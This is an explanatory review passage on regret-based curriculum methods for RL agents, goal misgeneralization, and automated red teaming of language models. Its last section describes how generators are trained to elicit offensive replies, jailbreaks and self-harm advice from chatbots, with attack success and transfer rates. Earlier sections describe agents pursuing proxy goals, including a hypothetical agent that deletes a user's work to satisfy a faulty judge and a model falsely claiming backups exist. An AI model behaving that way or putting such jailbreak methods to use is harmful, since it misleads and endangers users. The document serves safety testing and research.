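Rutherford and colleagues tested the PVL and MaxMC scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot crosses a cluttered space using laser distance readings. They took the best agent that PLR had trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 scenarios, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. An estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly and did not correlate with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that scenarios the agent had mastered ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is at fault, because the robot sees so little of its surroundings that its return is hard to predict.

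They also measured what the buffers contained, averaged over training.

| Scenarios | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| All randomly sampled | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Selected by learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The agent had already mastered most of what was in the PLR and ACCEL buffers, and the buffers were hardly more learnable than a random sample.

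The last row comes from the paper's own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). At regular intervals, SFL runs the current agent on thousands of random scenarios, keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), and trains on them until the next round of sampling. The extra attempts add little time in JaxNav because the simulator runs thousands of scenarios in parallel. An SFL training run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR or ACCEL. The extra attempts would take far longer with a language-model agent that needs minutes for each one.

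To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable scenarios and found the ones in which each agent did worst. They then reran each agent on its worst scenarios, so that bad luck in the first attempts wouldn't count against it. SFL did better on these worst cases than random sampling, PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav and in Minigrid, the standard maze benchmark. It also beat random sampling and PLR in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules vary from task to task. In single-robot JaxNav, the methods had similar average success over all the scenarios but differed in the worst cases, which are the ones that matter for rare failures.

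Two further experiments suggest that the problem was the estimates, not regret itself or replaying scenarios. In single-robot JaxNav, selecting solvable scenarios by 1 − p, which is close to true regret, worked about as well as SFL. Without the restriction to solvable scenarios, it did poorly because it favoured impossible ones. In the second experiment, Rutherford and colleagues replaced MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL, and both improved.

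The exact formula seems to matter less than leaving out scenarios that the agent always or never solves. Treating all the remaining scenarios as equally useful did worse than p(1 − p), but better than the earlier methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Favouring scenarios with a success rate near 99% did badly in JaxNav.

Rutherford and colleagues tested SFL only in deterministic environments with a clear success or failure, and its random sampling may rarely produce a usable scenario when there are a great many possibilities. A low success rate can also mean that the agent is ignoring the scenario's goal. Mitsides and colleagues found this when they had a language model write scenarios as code for Craftax, a survival game, and scored them by learnability. The agent could collect easy rewards, such as those for gathering resources, without pursuing the goal, which made the scenario look too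 hard. They added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game.

### Regret that no policy can remove

More accurate estimates of regret would worsen another problem, which Beukman and colleagues call regret stagnation. A generator that maximises true regret gets stuck on scenarios like the T-mazes described earlier, where the agent can only guess which arm holds the goal. Beukman and colleagues note that this hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates are so imperfect. In their own experiments, they gave the regret-based methods exact regret.

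One experiment used a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. The agent earned 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The program could show the answer or hide it, and hidden rounds multiplied the rewards by ten. An agent can only guess in a hidden round, so it has an unavoidable regret of about 19.7 there, and its regret in a visible round is at most 2. Robust PLR with exact regret therefore trained almost entirely on hidden rounds, and its agent failed even when it could see the answer.

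Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages.

1. Run ordinary regret-based training for a fixed time.
2. Start a new buffer, and reject any scenario that looks exactly like an earlier one to the agent throughout the episode.
3. Train on the new buffer, but update the agent only in situations that it can tell apart from those in earlier buffers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps. In practice a small number of stages, such as four, is enough.

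Beukman and colleagues prove that if each stage reaches equilibrium, regret on the scenarios already covered stays the same and the worst regret on the others never rises. In the lever game, the ReMiDi agent always chose correctly when it could see the answer, and did no worse than the Robust PLR agent when it had to guess. They also trained four simulated robots to walk, mixing in scenarios that required an arbitrary action the robot could not know. In tests of ordinary walking, ReMiDi's four-legged "ant" scored 257 and its "half-cheetah" 321, compared with −50 and −19 for Robust PLR.

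The main obstacle to using ReMiDi in other environments is that it requires checking whether a given series of observations could have come from an earlier scenario. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their environments, but they acknowledge that it may be impractical in others.

Learnability doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that guesses succeeds half the time in each T-maze, so both mazes get a learnability of 0.25, the highest possible. A file-handling agent could face the same situation if two users with identical folders made the same vague request but wanted different files deleted. Unless the agent can ask what they meant, it will keep failing one of them, and training with either score would keep repeating the pair.

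### Adding prediction error

TRACED keeps PVL and adds a second term to it. Cho and colleagues argue that PVL captures only errors in the value function, while regret also depends on how well the agent can anticipate the results of its actions. They train a separate network to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The new estimate is

estimated regret = PVL + α × average prediction error

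where α sets the weight of the second term. Cho and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the prediction error puts an upper limit on one component of regret. An upper limit doesn't show that the component is large, however, so the case for the extra term rests mainly on experiments.

After the agent trains on a scenario, TRACED also measures how much estimated regret falls on the scenarios replayed in the next round. This is the scenario's "co-learnability", which is unrelated to p(1 − p) despite the name. TRACED ranks scenarios by a weighted sum of estimated regret and co-learnability, and otherwise works like ACCEL.

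Cho and colleagues tested TRACED on 12 unfamiliar mazes and on six terrains for a simulated two-legged walker. They compared it with random sampling, Robust PLR, ACCEL and ADD, which generates scenarios with a diffusion model. They trained TRACED for 10,000 updates and reported results for the other methods at both 10,000 and 20,000.

| Method | Mazes solved, 10,000 updates | Mazes solved, 20,000 updates | Terrains solved, 10,000 updates | Terrains solved, 20,000 updates |
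|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 23% | 41% | 6% | 3% |
| Robust PLR | 45% | 65% | 7% | 6% |
| ADD | 28% | 55% | 6% | 5% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% | 29% | 34% |
| TRACED | 66% | – | 36% | – |

At equal training, TRACED's average share of attempts solved is 12 percentage points higher than ACCEL's in the mazes and 7 points higher on the terrains. Its lead over the best result at 20,000 updates is only 1 or 2 points, so the gain over that result is mostly in speed. A maze run took about 14 hours, compared with 32 for the longer Robust PLR run. Cho and colleagues stopped TRACED at 10,000 updates because success rates fluctuated after that point in one longer run each of TRACED and ACCEL.

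On much larger mazes, 51 squares across, TRACED solved 27% after 10,000 updates and ACCEL solved 20% after 20,000. TRACED and SFL did about equally well in a smaller comparison on JaxNav with several robots and three training runs per method.

It isn't clear which addition accounts for the improvement. In one set of maze runs, removing the prediction error lowered the share solved from 70% to 40%, while removing co-learnability lowered it only to 65%. In another set, the order was reversed, with 60% solved when the prediction error's weight was set to zero and 50% when co-learnability's was. Each figure comes from only a few training runs, and their results varied widely.

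The prediction error lets TRACED keep a scenario that the agent always fails, since the next observation can be hard to predict even when PVL is zero. But TRACED can also keep an impossible scenario for the same reason. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that the prediction error becomes a noisy signal in highly random environments.

### Can a trained generator beat random generation plus selection?

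For a long time, trained generators tended to do worse than methods that replay selected scenarios. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* notes that this was still true after Mediratta and colleagues made changes to stabilise PAIRED. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* combines the two approaches in a method called REPAIRED, in which PAIRED's generator supplies the new scenarios but the two agents learn only from replayed ones.

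DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation, 2026) addresses the generator's main problem, which is having to make dozens of choices before receiving any reward. The DEGen generator fills in squares of the maze only as they come into the agent's view, instead of building the whole maze in advance. The reward for each group of choices is the part of the regret estimate that builds up before the generator's next turn. This ties the reward more closely to the choices that produced it, and the generator doesn't have to fill in squares that the agent never sees.

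DEGen comes with a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). Suppose the value function predicts a return of 0.4 at the start of an attempt, then 0.7, then 0.3, with no reward along the way. If those predictions are right and the environment is deterministic, the agent reached a position worth 0.7 and then threw away 0.4. Leaving out discounting, the calculation over n steps is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = (highest value of "rewards so far + predicted future return" during the n steps) − (the same sum after step n)

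MNA takes a weighted average of this quantity over different values of n, then averages over the episode. It measures where the agent's prospects got worse, whereas PVL measures where the agent did better than predicted. Because overestimated values could give an impossible maze a high score, MNA is zero for any scenario the agent has never solved.

The experiments in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* used ordinary mazes, mazes with a locked door and a key, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes into place. In most random mazes with a key, the agent can reach the goal without using the key, but all the test mazes of this type required it. The table shows the share of test levels solved, averaged over eight training runs.

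| Method | Maze, 13×13 | Key maze, 13×13 | Key maze, 21×21 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 76% | 52% | – | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | – | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | – | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 43% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | – | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 31% | 21% |
| Generator that builds the whole maze first, with MNA | 34% | 8% | – | – |
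| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 80% | 49% |

A poor regret estimate can be worse than none. In the small key mazes, agents trained using PLR with PVL solved 3%, while those trained on randomly sampled mazes solved 52%, presumably because PVL favoured mazes that the agent could already solve without the key. No estimate was best in every environment. MNA helped ACCEL in the key mazes but cut its score from 51% to 21% in Sokoban.

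The results on small mazes give little reason to train a generator, because DEGen was only slightly ahead of the best selection methods and took about 26 hours per run, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. At 17×17, DEGen and PLR with MNA were nearly level, at 78% and 77%. At 21×21, DEGen's agent succeeded in almost twice as many attempts as the agent trained using PLR with MNA. Fewer random mazes require the key as mazes get larger, so selection methods have fewer useful mazes to choose from. But each method updated the agent the same number of times, and computing time differed, so the results don't show how well PLR would have done with DEGen's 26 hours.

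PAIRED did extremely poorly in the key mazes because its antagonist, trained on the same mazes as the target agent, hadn't learned to use the key either. MNA has a similar problem because it gives no score to a maze the agent has never solved. DEGen still learned to produce key mazes, but its generator would get no reward for a hazard that defeats the agent every time.

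## Can a regret-seeking generator expose an agent that learned the wrong goal?

A skilled agent can still fail because it learned the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in almost every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the cheese or to go to the corner, and both habits earn nearly the same reward in training. If the cheese is somewhere else, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will find its way to the corner efficiently and ignore the cheese.

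Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced it by training agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the same corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the agents still went to that corner. In CoinRun, a platform game, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end generally ran there and ignored a coin placed elsewhere.

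The reward was correct throughout, so this problem differs from a badly written reward, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent can have both problems. Learning the wrong goal also differs from incompetence, and it can do more damage. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. The agent got stuck when they flipped its view upside down. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected repeated penalties, although doing nothing would have scored about zero.

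An agent like this passes any test that resembles its training. But a mouse that goes to the corner has high regret in any maze where it could have reached cheese somewhere else, so a search for high regret ought to find exactly those mazes. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when this is guaranteed and tested how well current methods do it.

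### How the wrong goal survives ordinary training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese in a maze, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A scenario is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. Training on such scenarios never penalises the proxy. A scenario is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a constant C, where returns run from 0 to 1.

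Distinguishing scenarios make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The dangerous case is α close to 0 and β close to 1.

Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the theorem covers any policy whose average training return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

training return of π ≥ best training return − ε

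deployment return of π < best deployment return − βC

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing scenarios and at most 1 in distinguishing ones. Distinguishing scenarios make up a share α of training, so the policy's average loss is at most α.

Suppose distinguishing scenarios make up 0.1% of training (α = 0.001) and optimization stops within 1% of the best return (ε = 0.01). The proxy policy loses at most 0.001 in training, a tenth of the allowed gap. If 90% of deployment scenarios are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.45 in deployment. Training would have to get within 0.0005 of the best return to rule out the proxy policy.

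This shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will produce one. It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

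They also found that preferences from a first stage of training survived a second stage with a different target. But the second-stage mazes contained only the new target, so nothing in them discouraged the old preference, whereas a distinguishing scenario would have.

Language models may carry over proxies from earlier training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a useless key in a grid world systematically influenced an agent's behaviour, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. Developers can't list every such association in advance, so a method that doesn't require them to know the proxy would be valuable.

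### Why minimising the worst regret rules it out

The second theorem needs no knowledge of the proxy. Suppose a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest that any policy could achieve. Then, for every possible mix of deployment scenarios,

deployment return of π ≥ best deployment return − ε

Neither α nor β appears in the bound. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole scenario, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every scenario, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every scenario, and therefore in any mixture of scenarios.

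In the numerical example, the mouse that goes to the corner has a regret above 0.5 in some mazes. An exact regret-maximising generator would choose only the mazes with the highest regret, even if random sampling rarely produced them. The mouse's loss would then rise from 0.001 to more than 0.5, which is more than fifty times the tolerance, and training would have to continue until the mouse went to the cheese.

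An imperfect generator weakens the guarantee by the amount of regret it misses. If it always finds scenarios within 0.05 of the highest regret, the policy's possible shortfall grows from 0.01 to 0.06. But a generator that never encounters a maze with the cheese away from the corner can miss the whole 0.5, which leaves the guarantee of little use.

Hidden information weakens it too. If some regret is unavoidable in one scenario, a policy can have that much regret in other scenarios without raising its worst-case regret. This is the same problem as regret stagnation, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' staged training could address it.

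### Testing it in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds on a 13×13 grid. In each, a simple rule separates most of the distinguishing scenarios from the rest.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training scenario | Distinguishing scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
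| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing scenarios in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested every agent on distinguishing scenarios. Some agents trained on random samples, some with Robust PLR, which replays high-regret scenarios, and some with ACCEL, which also edits them. The experiments test regret as an objective using selection and editing, since neither method trains a generator model.

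Both methods ran with two estimates of regret. "Max-latest" is the highest return achieved so far in the scenario minus the agent's current average there. "Oracle-latest" replaces the highest return so far with the best possible return, computed exactly. A program does this by finding the shortest path in the cheese worlds and by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in Keys and Chests. Most realistic tasks have no such calculation available, so results with Oracle-latest indicate what a much better estimator might achieve.

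With random sampling, about 10% of training scenarios had to be distinguishing ones for agents to learn the right goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, agents still did well in ordinary scenarios and competently pursued the corner, the dish or the keys in distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task.

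Every regret method was robust at a 1% share in Cheese in the Corner, and some were also robust at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, including one scenario in 100,000.

These thresholds depend on the task. Langosco and colleagues had found that ordinary training on CoinRun improved greatly when only 2% of levels had randomly placed coins. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the wrong goal easier to learn by repeating the dish's position in six channels of the agent's input and giving the cheese only one. With one channel each, even random sampling was fairly robust at low shares. Adding channels for the dish made random sampling much worse but had little effect on the regret methods.

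Longer training also gives an agent more experience of rare scenarios. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing scenarios, random sampling gradually overcame the problem after 200 million steps. When these scenarios were rarer, random sampling still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret methods did after 200 million. Scoring scenarios requires extra attempts, so a regret run takes about twice as long as a random-sampling run with the same number of training steps, but that is far less than the 7.5-fold difference in steps.

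Selecting for low return instead of high regret failed badly. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored mazes had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes. Agents trained this way performed poorly even when the cheese was in its usual corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also took one maze, moved the cheese to each of 122 positions, and tested one agent from each training set-up. Some agents that did well overall still failed to get the cheese when it was in certain positions. An average over distinguishing mazes can hide these failures, which matters to a developer looking for rare ones.

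### When the search can't find the revealing scenario

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than random sampling. The estimate relies on the agent having achieved a good return at least once. The agent is unlikely to do that by chance in scenarios that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one, because chests are scarce in them.

Suppose an agent could open at most three chests in a distinguishing maze, but it has never opened more than one and now always opens one. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2 and the estimate is 0. In an ordinary maze where it once opened three chests and now averages two, the estimate is 1. The search therefore keeps the ordinary maze and drops the one that would have exposed the wrong goal. ACCEL can then fill its buffer with edited copies of the ordinary maze, and it did worse here than the less flexible Robust PLR, although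 it did well in the same world with the oracle.

One remedy Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest is to estimate the best return with a separate policy, as PAIRED does with its antagonist. But an antagonist trained on the same scenarios could easily learn the same proxy, as PAIRED's did in the key mazes when neither agent learned to use the key.

ACCEL's results also depended on what its edits could change. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting position, but they couldn't move the cheese out of the corner. So ACCEL could make more distinguishing mazes by editing a rare one it had already found, but it couldn't create the first one. A variant whose edits could put the cheese anywhere filled its buffer with distinguishing mazes with either estimate, even when the original supply contained none.

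That variant had a large advantage, though, because its edits could move the cheese. A developer who knows to allow that could have placed the cheese randomly from the start, and random sampling would then have been enough. Searching for regret is more useful when a great many changes are possible and nobody knows which one would expose the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable models to be better at finding or creating scenarios that expose it. This is plausible for language models, which can write situations that no fixed list of edits includes, but the grid-world experiments don't test it.

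If no available scenario separates the two goals, even a perfect search can't help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this, showing that training may return a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal when two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge badly elsewhere. A developer then needs a different approach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) lists methods that intervene directly on the concepts a model has learned.

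### When the reward is wrong in the rare cases

Everything so far assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing scenarios. This is true in the grid worlds, because the program rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever the cheese is. The assumption is harder to satisfy elsewhere, because distinguishing scenarios are rare in training, so a developer is less likely to have thought of them when writing the reward.

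Suppose that in nearly all the file-handling agent's training scenarios, folders labelled as temporary contain only junk. The intended goal is to delete what the user doesn't need, and the proxy is to delete whatever has a temporary label. A scenario where such a folder also holds the user's current work distinguishes the two. Suppose also that the judge only checks whether the temporary folders are empty. Its verdicts are right in ordinary scenarios but wrong in this one. An agent that deletes the work gets full marks and has zero regret, while an agent that spares it appears to have high regret. The generator would therefore keep producing the scenario until training had removed the good behaviour. Random sampling would rarely produce this scenario, so the same faulty judge would rarely push training in that direction.

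*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) analyses how such errors arise. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and leaves out lava because she doesn't expect any. The robot later drives through lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her lava-free tests, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she considers lava safe. The paper's method treats the written reward as a clue to what she wanted, keeps as possibilities all rewards that fit the training situations equally well, and plans cautiously where those rewards differ. In simulations the robot went round the lava, but the same caution could make it avoid harmless unfamiliar ground.

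The size of the reward matters as well as its direction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that an agent can fall short of the best possible return without doing harm, so results stated relative to that optimum can't distinguish an imperfect outcome from a catastrophic one. They propose comparing performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. In the file example, if losing the user's documents lowers the score by only 0.005 on the judge's scale, a policy that loses them can still be within the theorem's tolerance of 0.01.

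Minimax regret could, in principle, also cover some uncertainty about the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies proxy rewards that are only partly correlated with the true one. As future work, the paper suggests handling uncertainty about the strength of that correlation by training a policy to minimise its worst regret over the possible values. Methods such as Prioritized Level Replay would then choose among correlation values instead of mazes. The developer would still have to supply a range that includes the right value.

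## How is a language model trained to find another model's unsafe behaviour?

Generators for mazes and simulated roads fill in settings that a developer has listed in advance. No such list exists for messages to a language model, which can be anything a person might type, and a scenario for an agent may also include emails, files and web pages. Random sampling worked surprisingly well for mazes, but random strings of characters are gibberish. Most text generators therefore start as fluent language models, and training changes what they write.

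Nobody can calculate the best possible score for a reply to an arbitrary message either, but for many unsafe behaviours this matters less than it does in a maze. A chatbot can always avoid insulting the user, so if every inoffensive reply scores 1, the best possible score is always 1, and rewarding failure is the same as rewarding regret. The two rewards differ when the judge also scores helpfulness, because some requests have no reply that is both safe and useful.

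The score now comes from a judge instead of a simulation. The judge may be a program that searches the reply for a phone number, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model that compares the reply with a written description of the behaviour, called a rubric. If the judge wrongly flags a reply as unsafe, the generator gets the same score as it would for exposing a real fault.

### Questions that provoke offensive replies

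Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind set out the basic method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Another copy of Gopher wrote opening questions for conversations, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability r that the chatbot's reply was offensive.

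"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" compares four ways of generating test questions for a chatbot. The simplest was to prompt Gopher for a list of questions to ask someone. Without any training of the generator, this produced half a million questions, of which 3.7%, or more than 18,000, drew offensive replies. Adding successful questions to the prompt as examples raised the rate, as did fine-tuning the generator on them. Reinforcement learning, starting from the fine-tuned model, raised it to over 40%.

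The reward was −log(1 − r), which grows faster as the classifier becomes more certain. Moving r from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the reward as much as moving it from 0 to 0.9. The most successful generator had converged on one pattern, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A stronger KL penalty lowered the success rate but produced questions about as varied and difficult as those written by people paid to provoke chatbots.

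At most 19% of the trained generators' questions were offensive themselves, compared with 36% of the human testers' questions, so the generators didn't simply learn to be rude. Perez and colleagues conclude that automatic and manual testing find different failures. They also warn that a flawed classifier can miss whole kinds of harm, which no amount of generator training would reveal.

### Working back from a behaviour to a prompt

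A developer often wants to know whether a model will do one particular thing. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in work involving the non-profit research lab Transluce, trained generators called investigators to test this. An investigator receives a description of the behaviour and writes a single prompt intended to produce it. The same investigator is used for many behaviours, so a new one doesn't have to be trained for each.

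In the simplest version, the behaviour is an exact piece of text that the target should produce. Finding a prompt for it is a problem of inference, like working out a cause from its effect. Bayes' rule gives

p(prompt | response) ∝ p(prompt) × p(response | prompt)

A prompt ranks highly if it is plausible as text and also makes the response likely. An investigator that samples prompts in these proportions writes many different ones, whereas a search for the single best prompt would return only one. The training objective has a term for each requirement:

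average log p(response | prompt) + β₁ × variety of the prompts − β₂ × implausibility of the prompts

Variety is the entropy of the investigator's output, and implausibility is how improbable the prompts are under the target model. When the weights on both are 1, the best possible investigator samples prompts from exactly the distribution given by Bayes' rule.

In the first training stage, Li and colleagues gave the target model ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and fine-tuned the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. These pairs are easy to collect because they only require running the target model. After training on a million of them, the investigator could write prompts on the right topic, but those prompts often failed to produce the exact response.

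The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. For each desired response, the investigator writes several prompts. The program computes how likely the target is to give that response to each prompt, and training shifts the investigator toward the better prompt in each pair. This worked, but some investigators ended up mostly asking the target to repeat the desired text.

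The last stage repeats DPO with a changed reward:

log p(response | prompt) − λ × log p_earlier(prompt | response)

Here p_earlier is a combination of the investigators from earlier rounds. Prompts that they were likely to write now score lower, so a new investigator must find another approach. For example, after a round in which the investigator relied on repetition, the next one listed topics or facts that led naturally to the desired text. This is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimization, an older method that builds a solution by adding one component at a time.

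The table shows results for 4,096 pieces of ordinary text, with Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model, as the target. Scores are log-probabilities, so higher is better.

| Investigator | Average score | Average of best attempts | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After DPO | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

DPO gives the best prompts on average, but the combination does best when the developer can try several prompts and keep the most effective one, which is usually possible in a search for failures.

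### From exact text to a rubric

Few unsafe behaviours correspond to one exact sentence, so Li and colleagues also used rubrics. Each rubric pairs a question about the reply with the answer the investigator should bring about. A verifier model reads the reply, and the reward is the log-probability that the verifier gives to that answer. Training an investigator to write prompts directly from rubrics did significantly worse than using one model to write a response that satisfies the rubric and another to write a prompt to elicit that response.

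They tested rubrics for common misconceptions, such as the belief that red angers bulls, and for behaviours that resemble symptoms of personality disorders. They also tested compliance with harmful requests, using an agreeable opening sentence as the desired text. An investigator could earn the reward by eliciting a reply that opened agreeably but contained nothing harmful, so they added a judge to check the reply's content. Each attack success rate (ASR) below is the share of test behaviours for which at least one of 25 prompts worked.

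| Behaviour | Fine-tuned only | After DPO | All rounds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Asserting misconceptions | 82% | 84% | 85% |
| Symptom-like behaviour | 76% | 81% | 81% |

Optimising against the target helped a lot when the target had learned to refuse, but it added little for misconceptions, which this small model would already produce if the investigator prompted it 25 times on the right subject. In the two rubric tests, the same Llama model was both target and verifier, so those rates depend on how a small model graded its own replies.

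Prompts that the investigators developed against the 8-billion-parameter Llama worked for 98% of harmful requests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but for only 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most 28% on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues then replaced the real user conversations in the fine-tuning data, which might have contained attacks written by people, with synthetic ones. The success rate stayed at 100% on the original target but fell to zero on Claude and at most 8% on GPT-4o. So much of the investigator's success on other companies' models may have come from human attackers' examples.

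### When nearly every attempt scores zero

A judge's reward gives the generator nothing to learn from until an attempt succeeds. This was not a problem with Gopher, which failed on 3.7% of questions, so about a quarter of groups of eight questions would contain at least one success. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) selected harder cases, in which about 5,000 attempts per behaviour had produced no success.

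Rewarding the probability of an exact response avoids this problem. Even a very improbable response has some probability, and the generator can learn to raise it. But one exact response is too narrow to describe most behaviours. Transluce's propensity bound (PRBO) combines the flexible rubric with the smoother reward. The program takes replies from a proposal model, a version of the target modified to show the behaviour more readily, and checks how likely the real target is to write them. This way, it doesn't have to wait for the target to misbehave.

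Write p(y) for the probability that the target gives reply y to a certain prompt, and q(y) for the probability that the proposal model does. Suppose that the proposal model writes only replies that show the behaviour. The target's chance of showing it is at least the sum of p(y) over those replies, and multiplying and dividing by q(y) changes nothing:

chance of the behaviour ≥ Σ q(y) × [p(y) ÷ q(y)]

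The right-hand side is the average of p(y) ÷ q(y) over replies drawn from the proposal model. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

log(chance of the behaviour) ≥ average over the proposal's replies of [log p(y) − log q(y)]

For example, a target might sometimes assure users, without having checked, that their files are backed up. This example assumes that the target has only two ways of wording this and that the proposal model uses each half the time.

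| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability of wording 1 | 0.0008 | 0.008 |
| Target's probability of wording 2 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| True chance of the behaviour | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of seeing it in eight replies | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Average of log p − log q | −7.13 | −4.83 |
| Lower bound on the chance | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Prompt B is ten times as dangerous, but a generator that samples eight replies to each prompt will usually get no failures from either, whereas the bound shows the difference immediately.

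In practice the proposal model sometimes misses and the judge gives partial marks. The reward that Burzyński and colleagues report therefore includes the judge's score S, which in their version runs from −100 for no sign of the behaviour to 0 for full marks:

reward = λS(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)

The coefficient λ sets the score's weight in the reward. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of a quantity that is 1 if all the target's own replies get the maximum score and close to 0 if none of them shows the behaviour.

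A low bound doesn't show that the target is safe. If the proposal model in the example used wording 1 only 20% of the time, the bound for prompt A would fall to 0.04%, even though the target hadn't changed. The method also requires the target's probability for each reply, which developers of closed models seldom share.

Transluce used PRBO to train generators against open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, according to a summary of the lab's work in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. The generators elicited previously unknown behaviours, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Schwettmann's *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes one such case, in which the generator played a depressed user and a Qwen model advised the user to injure themselves.

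Burzyński and colleagues' own tests of PRBO gave mixed results. They trained one generator on eight kinds of prohibited request and tested it on 39 others. A single attempt succeeded 60% of the time against one open-weight model and 63% against another, compared with 7% and 56% when the generator was trained on the judge's score alone. But when they trained a separate generator for each hard behaviour, PRBO's success rate was near zero in 11 of 12 combinations of behaviour and target.

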